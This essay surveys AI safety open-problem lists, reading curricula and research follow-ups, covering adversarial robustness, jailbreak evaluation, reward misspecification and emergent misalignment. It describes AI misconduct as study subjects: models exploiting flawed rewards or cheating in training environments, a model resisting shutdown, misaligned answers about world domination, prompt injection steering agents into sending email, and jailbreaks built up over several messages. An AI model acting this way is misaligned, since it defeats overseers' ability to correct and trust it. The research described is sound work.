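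Amodei and colleagues also explained why the obvious solutions fail. A designer might penalise the agent for any difference between the room's present and original states, but the agent would then try to stop other people from changing anything. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing, but doing nothing is hard to define for a robot already holding a heavy box. For a newcomer, an account of failed first ideas is almost as useful as the problem itself, because it saves a few weeks of rediscovering them.

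*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has no difficulty ratings or time estimates, and a reader would have had to write most of the code. Its toy examples leave out much of what happens in practice. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) pairs three of the five problems with real cases to find what the original descriptions don't cover.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) appeared five years after the first list and offered a revised, larger collection under four headings. Robustness covers rare events and deliberate attacks. Monitoring means detecting misuse, faults and unexpected abilities. Alignment means giving systems good objectives, and some of its problems concern moral decisions. Systemic safety uses machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, such as cyberattacks.

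For each problem, Hendrycks and colleagues give a motivation and some research directions that people could begin within a few years. They expected most readers to be technical researchers already, and the list works as a starter agenda. A few directions come with a precise test. For example, a weather model is well calibrated if it rains 70% of the times the model gives a 70% chance of rain. A beginner can measure that for any model that states probabilities. Other directions, such as building a system that can philosophise at an expert level, would be too hard for most professionals.

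### A problem with an exact definition

The best-known problem in robustness is more precise than anything in these two lists. In 2013, researchers reported that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it. The problem is to build a classifier that withstands every such change up to a fixed size.

A classifier f takes an image x, which is a long list of numbers, and gives a score to each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. If the correct label is y, an attacker succeeds by finding a change δ that meets two conditions:

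argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The first condition means that a wrong label gets the highest score for the altered image. The second means that no number in the image changes by more than the limit ε. Researchers also use other limits, such as one on the overall size of the change, but the logic stays the same.

Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships, with ε set to 8/255. Computers usually store the brightness of each colour in a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The attacker may therefore change each number by at most 8, or about 3% of the range, which is too little to stop a person from recognising what is in the photograph.

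Such small changes can do harm because their effects add up. A simple classifier might multiply each number in the image by a weight and add up the results. An attacker can change every number by ε in whichever direction lowers the correct label's score, which reduces that score by ε times the sum of the sizes of all the weights. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so if every weight has a size of 0.01, the score falls by about 0.96, although each number contributes only about 0.0003. Real networks are more complicated, but they also add up thousands of small contributions.

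Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change, including no change at all. Suppose a classifier labels 90 out of 100 unchanged images correctly, and an attacker finds changes that make it mislabel 30 of those 90. Its robust accuracy is then at most 60%. It could be lower, because the attacker can't try every change and may have missed some that would work on the other 60. Calculating the exact figure is impractical for large networks, so researchers usually report this upper limit.

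A weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. One published defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. A standard set of attacks reduced that to 18.5%, and restarting one of those attacks 30 times from different random points reduced it to 7.4%.

### How a leaderboard made progress countable

That example comes from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which set up a shared leaderboard for such defences. Researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on the subject by then, and readers often couldn't tell which defences worked. The leaderboard tests every classifier on the same images, with the same limit and the same four attacks. Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier attacks failed.

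Croce and colleagues also restricted which classifiers people could enter. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the classifier's scores respond to a small change in each pixel. If a designer hides the gradient or adds randomness, the attack may fail even though the classifier is no more robust. The leaderboard excludes three kinds of design that tend to have this effect. Entrants must have a public paper and share their model with the organisers, who repeat the test. When somebody finds a better attack on a listed model, the organisers record the lower score.

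With these rules in place, researchers could track progress by comparing models' robust accuracy. The 2019 model used as an example in RobustBench's installation guide has a robust accuracy of 59.53% on CIFAR-10. The leading model in March 2021 had 66.56%, and by 2024 the highest figure was 73.71%, which was still at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026. Another model had reached 75.28% against the four standard attacks, but a further attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, so it ranks second.

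This problem gives a beginner everything on the checklist except the prerequisites and a time estimate. The problem statement and the test are exact, a few lines of code load a defended model and some test images, and the organisers check serious entries. Someone who knows a little Python could attack a published model on the first day and compare the result with a known score.

Beating the leader is harder, since its makers trained it with 300 million synthetic images, but smaller contributions are still possible. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) adds a safeguard to a training method that produces robust networks with little compute but sometimes collapses partway through. In four runs with a small network, none collapsed, and the average robust accuracy was 50.45%, 0.46 points above the strongest published method of the same low-compute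 kind. A gain this small would be meaningless if each group used its own images and attacks.

Measuring something a leaderboard leaves out can also make a good project. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined how much these defences reduce ordinary accuracy, which researchers rarely report. Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench with undefended networks, using accuracy on unaltered images. The defended CIFAR-10 models, the largest group, scored 7.6 points lower on average than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap was 17.5 points. These averages are approximate because Bunzel found an exact counterpart for only 90 of the models. The comparison used only published figures, so a careful newcomer could have made it without training any networks.

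Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. That could mean the existing results have become too hard to improve on, or that researchers have moved to other problems.

### What the exact definition leaves out

Croce and colleagues call resistance to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and they warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues advised researchers not to concentrate too much on any one simplification of the problem. They gave the example of malware, which doesn't have to resemble a harmless program as long as it gets past the detector. Similarly, someone who wants to fool a copyright filter can rotate the picture, which is obvious to any viewer and changes the pixels far more than the small-change limit allows.

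The simplified problem is still of some use as a guide to the real one. When Croce and colleagues compared many CIFAR-10 models, those with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on images from other sources and on images with ordinary damage such as blur. This is a correlation across one collection of models, and it concerns accidental failures more than deliberate attacks, but it suggests that work on the narrow problem can bring some wider benefit.

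Language models made the gap much larger. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that problems in this field have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They first called the paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, then changed the title to *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* for a 2026 conference. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the 2021 list.

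Jailbreaks are their main example. A jailbreak succeeds when the output is harmful, which has no formal definition, whereas an attack on an image classifier succeeds when the label is wrong. Image attacks are limited to small changes so that the right answer stays the same. Jailbreaks have no natural limit like this, because a dangerous answer is dangerous however the user phrased the question, so researchers let attackers write anything. This allows some silly cases, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful text that the user has just supplied.

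The search for attacks has become harder too. An attacker can change pixel values by tiny amounts, following the gradient towards a wrong answer, but words don't allow such small changes, and automated searches often produce gibberish. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks by hand, for instance by building up to a request over several messages. So a defender who wants to measure the worst case can't just run a program, the way RobustBench's organisers do.

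Scoring can also be unreliable. Researchers often have a second language model judge whether an answer is harmful, and some of these judges count anything short of a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is useless. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score while sharing all the judge's mistakes. A model that refuses every request would also look very safe. When companies update their models without notice, later researchers may be unable to repeat the test.

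Machine unlearning has changed in the same way. It once meant removing the influence of a particular training example, so that the result was indistinguishable from a model that had never seen it. That goal was precisely defined, and researchers found ways to meet it exactly. With language models, people now want to remove whole topics, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. Nobody can list every sentence that contributed to such knowledge, and it isn't clear where the topic ends.

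#### Replies to the argument

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections, including that researchers have only moved from toy problems to real ones, which were always this hard. The malware example supports this objection, since detectors faced unrestricted attackers long before language models existed.

Rando and colleagues answer another objection, that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than protecting an image classifier because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, while the classifier must still recognise cats. They argue that an attacker can split a forbidden question into several harmless ones and combine the answers, which makes it unclear which output the model should have withheld.

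A more direct reply is that newer models are plainly harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but they see almost no improvement against the best ones. Their new title therefore overstates their case. Better protection against typical attacks is progress for a company whose users mostly try simple tricks, but it matters much less where a single successful attack could do great damage.

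Some problems with language models still have a clear test of success. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. If the attacker wants the agent to send an email, anyone can check whether it sent one. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that success is easy to check here, although the attacker's options remain unlimited and a realistic test environment is hard to build. A newcomer could start by adding one task to an existing environment.

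Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers decide whether they want to expose a real danger or gain scientific understanding. Those exposing a danger can work on a vague problem, because a convincing demonstration is valuable even without an exact measure of harm. For scientific understanding, researchers should choose a formal sub-problem, where results can build on one another. Rando and colleagues doubt that the field can solve the vague problems if it can't make progress on the formal ones.

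One such sub-problem would let the attacker add only a fixed-length prefix to a harmful request. With an open model and an agreed list of requests, a beginner could start on it quickly and compare defences fairly. But blocking these attacks would be only weak evidence that a defence could stop someone who can reword the request and keep trying for twenty messages.

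## How do reading curricula and starter agendas prepare people for these problems?

Before comparing defences against attacks that use a fixed-length prefix, a beginner has to know how a language model processes a prompt, how an attacker searches for a prefix, and how to run the model and the search on borrowed hardware. Open-problem lists either require this knowledge or link to it, while a reading curriculum teaches it in a planned order.

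Order matters partly because some terms are defined using others. A probe, for example, is a simple classifier that works from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. A course can explain activations before probes, but without one, every newcomer has to look up the same terms and work out how they relate. On Manifund's crowdfunding page *AI Safety Atlas*, a supporter of one textbook project complained that this repeated work takes up hours that could have gone into research.

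Curricula also let people practise on problems with known answers. In new research, a flat graph may mean that the idea was wrong or that the code has a bug, and a beginner often can't tell which. If the exercise repeats a published experiment whose graph slopes upwards, a flat graph is much more likely to mean a bug. Kuhn described science students learning in much the same way, from shared worked examples.

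### The main curricula

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free online course for technical people new to the field. It takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, learners spend two to three hours reading and writing, then two hours discussing the material with about eight others and an expert. They should already know roughly how developers train language models, and BlueDot has a two-hour course for those who don't.

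This course is a survey, so it doesn't teach learners enough to reverse engineer a network. In the last unit, they choose a focus for their own work. Afterwards they can apply for a separate project course, where an expert helps them produce a first contribution. People who don't code can do a written project there instead, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*.

*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) is an online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety for policymakers as well as engineers. Its chapters follow the order of an argument. The opening chapters cover what AI systems can do, what could go wrong and what people might do about it. The chapter on evaluations explains how to find out what a system does, and the next one, on specification, covers how to state what it should do. The known methods for stating this have limits, which lead into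 the chapters on generalisation and oversight.

Apollo Research's starter guide for evals and Nicholas Carlini's reading list on adversarial machine learning suit people who have already chosen a subfield.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is mostly programming. Its exercises are free online, and it runs a course in London. The 2026 course had an optional week on neural networks, then a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations, and a final week for projects. Participants mostly work through the exercises in pairs, with a few short readings. ARENA says it isn't a true entry-level programme, and applicants have to pass a coding test.

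People studying alone have no such filter. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, recommends aiming first for two exercise sets, one on building a transformer and one introducing mechanistic interpretability. Kaieda could follow the mathematics but kept getting stuck on the shapes of arrays. A language model's activations form an array with three dimensions (which text, which position in the text, and which of the values at that position), and the exercises constantly rearrange such arrays. This is only one learner's experience, but an expert listing a problem's prerequisites could easily forget to include array manipulation.

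### How a paper becomes an exercise

One ARENA exercise set is based on a study of how a small language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

To make such a set, the writer first reproduces the study's main results, borrowing existing code wherever possible. For several sets, this took one very intense weekend. The writer works in a notebook that mixes code with explanations, including notes on anything that was confusing at first. The writer then divides the notebook into exercises that should each test one idea. Students fill in the missing code, and automatic tests check whether it works correctly.

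Deciding what to leave out is difficult. The study relies on path patching. A researcher runs the model on two sentences with different names, copies one component's output from one run into the other, and lets the change travel along a single route through the network. If the model's answer changes, that route mattered. Path patching has many variants, some complicated, so the set starts with the simplest, in which the change goes straight to the model's final internal state.

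In an exercise set on superposition, the original code calculated an important quantity inside a plotting function, where students would probably have overlooked it. The writer moved the calculation out and made it an exercise. The writer also often turns places where they got stuck into hints.

Each part should end with something satisfying to look at, such as a graph or a model's output, which rules out some respectable papers as exercises. Causal tracing, an influential method for finding where a model stores a fact, never became an exercise because it was no longer a very active area of research and it requires a lot of careful execution but involves few new ideas.

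A finished exercise can lead directly to a starter problem. For example, one of ARENA's suggested final projects is to use path patching on a different behaviour of the same model. The student starts with working code and a solved case to check it against, which is more than most entries on an open-problem list provide.

AI systems can now write much of this code. *New ARENA material*, which announced a large expansion in early 2026, drops the old advice to do the exercises without AI help. It recommends that more people use language models to move faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. The remaining reason to take a course is that someone has tested the code, explained where each topic fits and built in some practice at doubting results. In one exercise, students have to explain why an attempt to change a model's behaviour by altering its activations failed. In another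 set, they vary the test environment to find out whether a model that resisted being shut down was misaligned or had misunderstood the situation.

BlueDot Impact assigns a reading on the same question. Learners can follow the reading's argument in under an hour, while ARENA's students spend a day or two learning how to test it.

### How much of each syllabus concerns value specification?

The table counts each top-level unit or chapter once, under the subfield that is its main subject or, if there is none, under "other". It includes BlueDot's 2023 course for comparison.

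| Syllabus | Units or chapters | Value specification | Interpretability | Evaluations | Robustness | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, 2026 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| ARENA, 2026 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Grey and colleagues, 2024 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact, 2023 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

These numbers are small, and the rule slightly undercounts value specification. BlueDot's current course has a 1 hour 10 minute segment called "Teaching AI right from wrong", which doesn't count because it is one of three in a unit on training. Interpretability takes 2 hours 35 minutes, and evaluations take 2 hours 40 minutes if the learner studies one company's safety tests. Counting required readings narrows the gap a bit further. Five concern value specification, including two in the opening unit about systems that exploit badly chosen goals, and the interpretability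 unit has nine.

ARENA leans further towards interpretability. Of the 33 exercise sets that Kaieda lists, twelve are in the interpretability chapter and five are in the evaluations chapter. The closest topic to value specification is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in the reinforcement learning chapter. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. A student who implements it learns how to convey people's preferences to a model, but not how to decide whose preferences should count or what to do when they conflict. The Atlas chapter also deals mainly with ways of conveying a goal, though it covers more of them and explains how they fail.

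The zeros for robustness are odd, because its best-known problem is so well defined. The subject does appear in units on other topics. BlueDot Impact's unit on limiting harm, for example, includes a reading on a defence against jailbreaks. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* describes an older course that had a whole section on robustness. Today a newcomer who wants to attack a model from RobustBench would get more direct preparation from Carlini's list than from any of the general courses.

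BlueDot's course has changed its emphasis since 2023. It then had a unit on reward misspecification, meaning rewards that fail to capture what the designer wanted, and another on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. The current course has no unit on either topic and has added one on evaluations. A student group at MIT still spent a week on misspecified rewards in the summer of 2026, according to MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026).

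One possible reason for the shift is that teachers prefer things they can measure. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), which introduces another course, makes measurement one of its two main themes because AI researchers have repeatedly improved whatever they could measure. It adds that safety is often harder to measure than other goals. This is one teacher's reason, and BlueDot may have had others, such as the growing number of jobs in evaluations.

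### Anthropic's tasting menu

In the last part of its unit on training, BlueDot Impact assigns a starter agenda, *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic's Alignment Science team asked its members to describe problems they thought important, then sorted the answers under headings such as oversight, monitoring and robustness. Anthropic called the result a "tasting menu". The company wasn't offering research support, and it included many of the directions because it lacked the capacity to pursue them itself.

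Some entries are hardly more than questions, such as whether models form plans. An entry on faulty oversight is much more concrete. It concerns a model that is clever enough to learn its supervisor's mistakes and exploit them, like a student who discovers that a teacher gives high marks for certain wrong answers. Anthropic suggests a way to create this situation on purpose:

1. Start with a correct reward, R*, and add systematic errors to get a flawed reward, R.
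2. Make sure the model knows about the errors, for instance by describing them in its instructions.
3. Train the model on R, with or without a technique that is supposed to help.
4. Score the trained model with R*.

Suppose the task is arithmetic. R* gives a point for every correct answer, and R also gives a point for any answer that ends in zero. The model can get full marks from R by answering "10" to every question, though almost all its answers are wrong. Suppose training on R* would produce 90% correct answers and training on R produces 5%. A researcher then adds a second model that argues against each answer before R scores it, and the result rises to 60%. The technique has recovered (60 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about 65%, of the accuracy lost to the errors in R.

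The experiment has a clear test only because the researcher had R* from the start, which is easy with arithmetic. If the task were to give a couple good advice about whether to have children, somebody would first have to decide what R* was, and the four steps don't help with that. The entry therefore covers how to enforce a standard but leaves open how to choose one, which is also part of value specification.

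### The Alignment Project's questions for specialists

The Alignment Project from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) funds research on preventing harm from misaligned AI. Its agenda instead divides the work by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* advises readers to go straight to their own field. The agenda covers some fields in far more detail than others, mostly because the institute and its collaborators had already worked in them, so a short section doesn't mean the area matters less.

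UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, for example, is a section for learning theorists, who study mathematically what a system can learn from data. It restates safety worries in terms these researchers already use. The worry that a model might behave well in training and badly afterwards becomes a question about inductive bias: when many models fit the same training data, what determines which one training produces? Each topic has a summary, a reason to care, and some suggested reading. The section separates questions with an existing literature from those where UK AISI knew of no earlier work.

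One question in the latter group is how quickly models forget safety constraints as developers continue to train them, and whether mathematics can put an upper limit on the rate. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests at first. After t more training steps it refuses a share a(t), so it has forgotten 0.98 − a(t). A limit on forgetting might take the form

0.98 − a(t) ≤ 0.0001 · t

If somebody proved this for a realistic kind of training, a developer would know that 1,000 more steps could reduce refusals by at most ten percentage points, from 98% to 88%. But a limit can be correct without being useful, such as the obvious one that a 98% refusal rate can't fall by more than 98 percentage points.

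Here is how the two entries do on the beginner's checklist.

| What a beginner needs | Anthropic's flawed reward | UK AISI's forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear statement | Yes | Short, but "forget" and "safety constraints" need definitions |
| Test of success | Score against R* | A measurement for one half, a proof for the other |
| Starting materials | Methods to try; no code or data | General readings; no known earlier work |
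| Prerequisites | Not stated | Not stated, but written for learning theorists |
| Time estimate | None | None |
| Someone to check the result | None offered | None named; funding when a round is open |

Neither entry suits a first-year student working alone. Anthropic's entry needs someone who has trained a language model with rewards, such as a machine-learning engineer or a doctoral student. A first-year student who knows some Python could try a smaller version that doesn't involve training a model. They would collect 50 answers to each question, keep the one that R rates highest, and see how often R* agrees.

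UK AISI's question suits a trained specialist from outside the field. A learning theorist knows what a useful limit looks like and which assumptions colleagues will object to, and probably has a colleague who can check a proof. Training and colleagues in the discipline fill most of the gaps in the right-hand column. A student could still do the measuring half by training a small public model on harmless text and testing its refusals every hundred steps, but without the theory it would be hard to tell whether the results apply to any other model.

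The agendas also differ in funding. Anthropic offered readers none, while UK AISI wanted them to apply for grants, including for ideas not on its list. Applications were closed in March 2026, and the institute expected to reopen them that summer.

### A dissenting reading list

*If I Were Emperor of New AI Safety Researcher Training*, a blog post from April 2026, proposes a reading list for newcomers as an alternative to spending their first weeks on recent technical work. Most of the books on it are decades old and come from outside AI safety. The post's writer would add these to the field's usual classics, arguing that too many safety researchers are naive about power and about how technology changes societies.

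Everyone would read *The Abolition of Man* (1943), in which C. S. Lewis argues that people who give up any firm moral grounding have nothing left to pursue except power and control. The blogger also recommends Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) on how complicated systems fail, and Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on problems of coordination. Newcomers would also use a leading AI model for about 20 hours on tasks they care about and log everything that surprised them.

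The blogger labels all this as opinion and offers no evidence that people who read these books do better research. Some of the complaint is out of date, or at least doesn't fit every course, because BlueDot Impact assigns readings on how a small group could use AI to seize power and on how people might gradually lose influence to machines. But a learner could finish BlueDot's course or ARENA's without studying any moral philosophy, and someone who wants to work on what goals an AI should have will need some.

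Lewis introduces that question better than another exercise on attention heads would, but his work is much harder to turn into an exercise. The blogger remarks that several of the older books examine a severe problem at length and then apologise for having no answer, so students who read them have nothing to check their own answers against.

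## Do these lists bring newcomers into research?

A list can be clear, current and well supported and still attract only people who would have found a project anyway. Testing whether it brings anyone into research would require comparing people who used a list with similar people who didn't. A training programme that turns away several hundred applicants could do this by sending a random half of them a list of open problems with difficulty ratings and starter code, and the rest only a reading list. Six months later, judges who didn't know which list each person had received would review the finished projects.

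Nobody seems to have published a comparison like this. One obstacle is the number of participants needed. If 20% of people finished a project without the list and 30% with it, that would be a large effect for a free document, but an experiment would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing people who chose to use a list with people who didn't would be easier but much less informative, since those who go looking for research problems are probably keener to begin with.

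The remaining evidence is sign-up sheets, comments and later papers, which record what some people worked on but not what they would have done without a list.

### What people recorded about Nanda's problems

The best record is Jay Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. In a copy from September 2025, the first 98 problems cover three of Nanda's nine categories and the start of a fourth. Nineteen of them, about a fifth, have an entry under "Existing Work".

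| Problems | Number | With existing work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated A | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| All other ratings | 85 | 11 | 13% |
| Toy language models | 23 | 0 | 0% |
| Real language models | 38 | 6 | 16% |
| Algorithmic tasks | 33 | 11 | 33% |
| Superposition (first four only) | 4 | 2 | 50% |

The gap between A problems and the rest remains even if some doubtful entries are counted differently. The entry for problem 3.3, on modular addition, links to work on finding the largest number in a list, so it may be in the wrong row. Another A problem has a link to someone's code that could belong in either column, and the count excludes it. Depending on how these two are treated, seven, eight or nine of the 13 A problems have recorded work. Five more problems have a range that starts at A, such as A–B, and none of them has any recorded work. Adding them to the A group reduces its share to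 44%, still about three times the share for the remaining problems.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because results varied widely among problems with the same rating. Five of the 11 algorithmic problems rated B have existing work, compared with none of the 16 B problems on toy language models. In a typical algorithmic problem, such as five-digit addition, a program can check the network's answers. A typical toy-model problem is to find an interesting neuron, or to look for differences between two-layer and three-layer models. People finished more of the problems that had a clear test of success, as we would expect from the beginner's checklist.

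There are other explanations, though. Nanda's own analysis of modular addition gave people a method to copy for the algorithmic tasks. The five B problems with existing work are also the first five under their heading, so some people may have just started at the top of the list.

#### What the count can't settle

People report their own work in the spreadsheet, and someone who gave up after a month had little reason to say so. A blank cell therefore doesn't prove that nobody tried the problem. Some entries are for unfinished work. One is described as a partial solution, and another links to a "preliminary" account of how GPT-2 Small chooses pronouns.

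An entry also doesn't prove that the list led to the work. Five of the 19 entries link to research papers, but the spreadsheet doesn't record whether the researchers had seen Nanda's problems. Someone may have matched the papers to the problems afterwards. The note beside one of these papers says only that it "may tackle" the problem.

The first 98 problems may be unrepresentative too. Many of the A problems later in the list ask people to look for particular kinds of neuron. If those problems drew as little recorded work as the toy-model problems, the share of A problems with recorded work would be much lower across the whole list.

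A few entries show how people came to a problem. One person chose the bracket-closing problem for a BlueDot project. Another wanted to study a network that plays the board game Othello for a bachelor's thesis. One of the linked solutions was the final project for a university course, and others came from hackathons. These people got a topic from the list, but they already had a deadline, and several probably had a teacher. If that is typical, lists may work best as a supplement to courses and supervisors, but there are too few of these entries to tell whether it is.

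### Follow-ups to emergent misalignment

In February 2025, researchers reported that training a language model on the narrow task of writing insecure code made it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Soon afterwards they published *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, which lists 22 ideas for follow-up work.

This list has no difficulty ratings or time estimates, but it does have public code and some blunt warnings. Two models trained in exactly the same way can differ in how often they misbehave, and so can one model when a question is slightly reworded. The researchers therefore recommend training at least a couple of models for every variation. They estimate that one training run costs about $32 on GPT-4o, which showed the strongest effect at the time. A student who wants to know how much harmless code it takes to cancel the effect might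 compare four mixtures with three models each. Those 12 runs would cost about $384 for training alone.

Later papers took up several of the ideas. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* alone covers five:

- **New training data.** It introduced three new datasets.
- **A stronger effect.** Small models trained on them gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% before.
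- **Other models.** The effect appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including a model with only half a billion adjustable numbers.
- **Full training.** The original researchers had trained their open models with LoRA, a cheap method that adds a small set of new numbers to a model and adjusts only those. The effect also appeared when all of the model's numbers could change.
- **Different settings.** It appeared even with the smallest possible LoRA addition, known as rank 1.

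Another idea was to look for the effect in a more realistic setting, perhaps by rewarding a model in an environment where it could cheat. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites a late 2025 paper that does this, about models that learned to cheat in a company's own training environments. The list also includes the question of why models learn to be bad in general when they could learn only to write bad code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites a paper on that question, "Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard", by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Neel Nanda and a colleague.

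Under the same heading, the list includes the question of whether different misaligned models have something in common internally. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) starts by comparing the behaviour of three models, trained on medical, financial and sports data, which gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts on unrelated subjects. It then measures how much training raised each model's preference for a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one. The preference rose for all 50 pairs of answers in two of the models and for 49 in the third. The shift was very similar across the three models, though the medical model had written the answers, which may have made the models look more alike.

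At least seven of the 22 ideas therefore have a later paper on the same question. That is a good record for a list its writers called "relatively low-effort", but weak evidence of influence. Anyone who read the original paper would have wondered whether the effect appears in other models, and the researchers had said they would try some of the ideas themselves. A better test would be one of their stranger suggestions, such as training a model to predict harsh penances for lists of sins, then seeing whether it becomes religious in other conversations. If a paper on that appeared, the list would be its most likely source.

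It is also unclear how much of this work came from newcomers. Nanda, who co-authored one of the papers, is one of the field's most experienced supervisors, and few beginners have access to a company's training environments. A better example of newcomers' work is *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* (2025). In the final project week of an ARENA course, Tennant, Timm and colleagues repeated the original experiment, extended it and tested ways to reverse the effect. Their project fits the list well, but they could equally have got the idea from the original paper.

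#### Help in the comments

Beginners described their work in the comments under the list. One, who was very new to alignment, had worked out which rented chips could run the code but was stuck on bugs in the tests. Another trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the insecure code, asked each question five times and found no misaligned answers.

Someone replied that five attempts might be too few, since one of the original models misbehaved only about 5% of the time. At that rate, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in five answers to a question is 0.95⁵, or 77%. They also recommended a version of the questions that brings out the effect more strongly. The beginner got this advice by posting a comment, and an experienced supervisor would have said much the same.

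Other commenters tried a large Llama model. One got a single alarming answer, in which the model said that as ruler of the world it would set up global surveillance and start wars. Asking the same question 1,000 more times produced nothing as bad. The original researchers had also run brief tests on this model and found no effect. A later comment under *open problems in emergent misalignment* corrected the impression that Llama might be immune. Llama models do become misaligned, but they need different training data, such as the risky financial advice from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*.

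### Stale claims, duplicated work and too few mentors

In Bailey's spreadsheet, 17 problems have an entry under "Currently Working On", and eight of those have no existing work listed beside them. By September 2025, five of the eight entries were more than a year old and another had no date. Some of the people who claimed these problems may have finished without reporting it, but a newcomer can't tell an abandoned claim from an active one and may avoid a problem that nobody is working on.

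The second copy of Nanda's list made this worse. In November 2023, someone signed up in Bailey's spreadsheet to train one network on several arithmetic tasks and compare it with networks trained on one task each. In January 2024, someone else signed up for the same problem on Kunvar's version, and neither entry mentions the other. Kunvar's version has no dated sign-ups after April 2024, but people were still adding their names to Bailey's more than a year later.

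The emergent misalignment researchers decided not to track who was working on what, because they thought most of their problems were so open-ended that separate groups probably wouldn't duplicate each other's work. That assumption is reasonable for a problem like "find new datasets", but less so for narrow questions. For example, one commenter, who had borrowed a chip from a friend for a few weeks, planned to reduce the rank of the LoRA adapter step by step to 1. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reported success at rank 1.

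The harm from duplicated work depends on what the person wants. Two students who solve the same problem both learn from it, and if they agree, each has some evidence that the result is right. But a student who hoped to publish something new has lost a summer's work. Duplication is most likely on popular topics and on problems that come with a worked example, which are also the easiest places for a beginner to start.

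Better record-keeping would help less with the difficulty of checking results. In research on emergent misalignment, researchers usually use a language model to classify answers to open-ended questions as misaligned or not. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* accepts that the effect is real but argues that these tests aren't yet reproducible enough for teaching projects or for precise comparisons between models. Its audit was small, with one trained model, one set of answers and one human annotator, and it deliberately included many hard cases. Still, a beginner who reduces the rate of misaligned answers from 27% to 22% would need someone to ask whether the model had changed or only the scoring.

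People who can ask such questions are scarce. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a fellowship programme for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations said they lacked senior people to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so even organisations with money hire very selectively and prefer people who need little supervision.

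According to the interviews, employers also trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong reference from a colleague they knew, more than credentials, job interviews or even publications. A newcomer who solves a listed problem alone may have learned a great deal but still has nobody to vouch for them. Some employers thought that even a three-month fellowship was too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

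MATS Research describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, and most of the people it interviewed were on the hiring side, so the report can't be used to estimate how many beginners gave up for lack of a mentor. But the shortage of mentors it describes would limit how many newcomers any list could bring into research. Even if a list quickly drew many more people to interpretability, each of them would eventually need some of a mentor's time.

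### When an AI agent can do the exercise

AI agents can do a growing share of projects like these. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When an agent succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

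Nanda allowed a few days to two weeks for an A problem. If "a few" means three and a working day is eight hours, that is 24 to 80 hours, so the shortest A problems are already within 27 hours. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes clear that the two scales measure different things.

| | Nanda's A problems | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Whose time | A beginner who has learned the basics | A skilled professional who is new to the task |
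| Where the figure comes from | One researcher's rough guess | Mostly timed attempts by people |
| Kind of work | Small research questions | Mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
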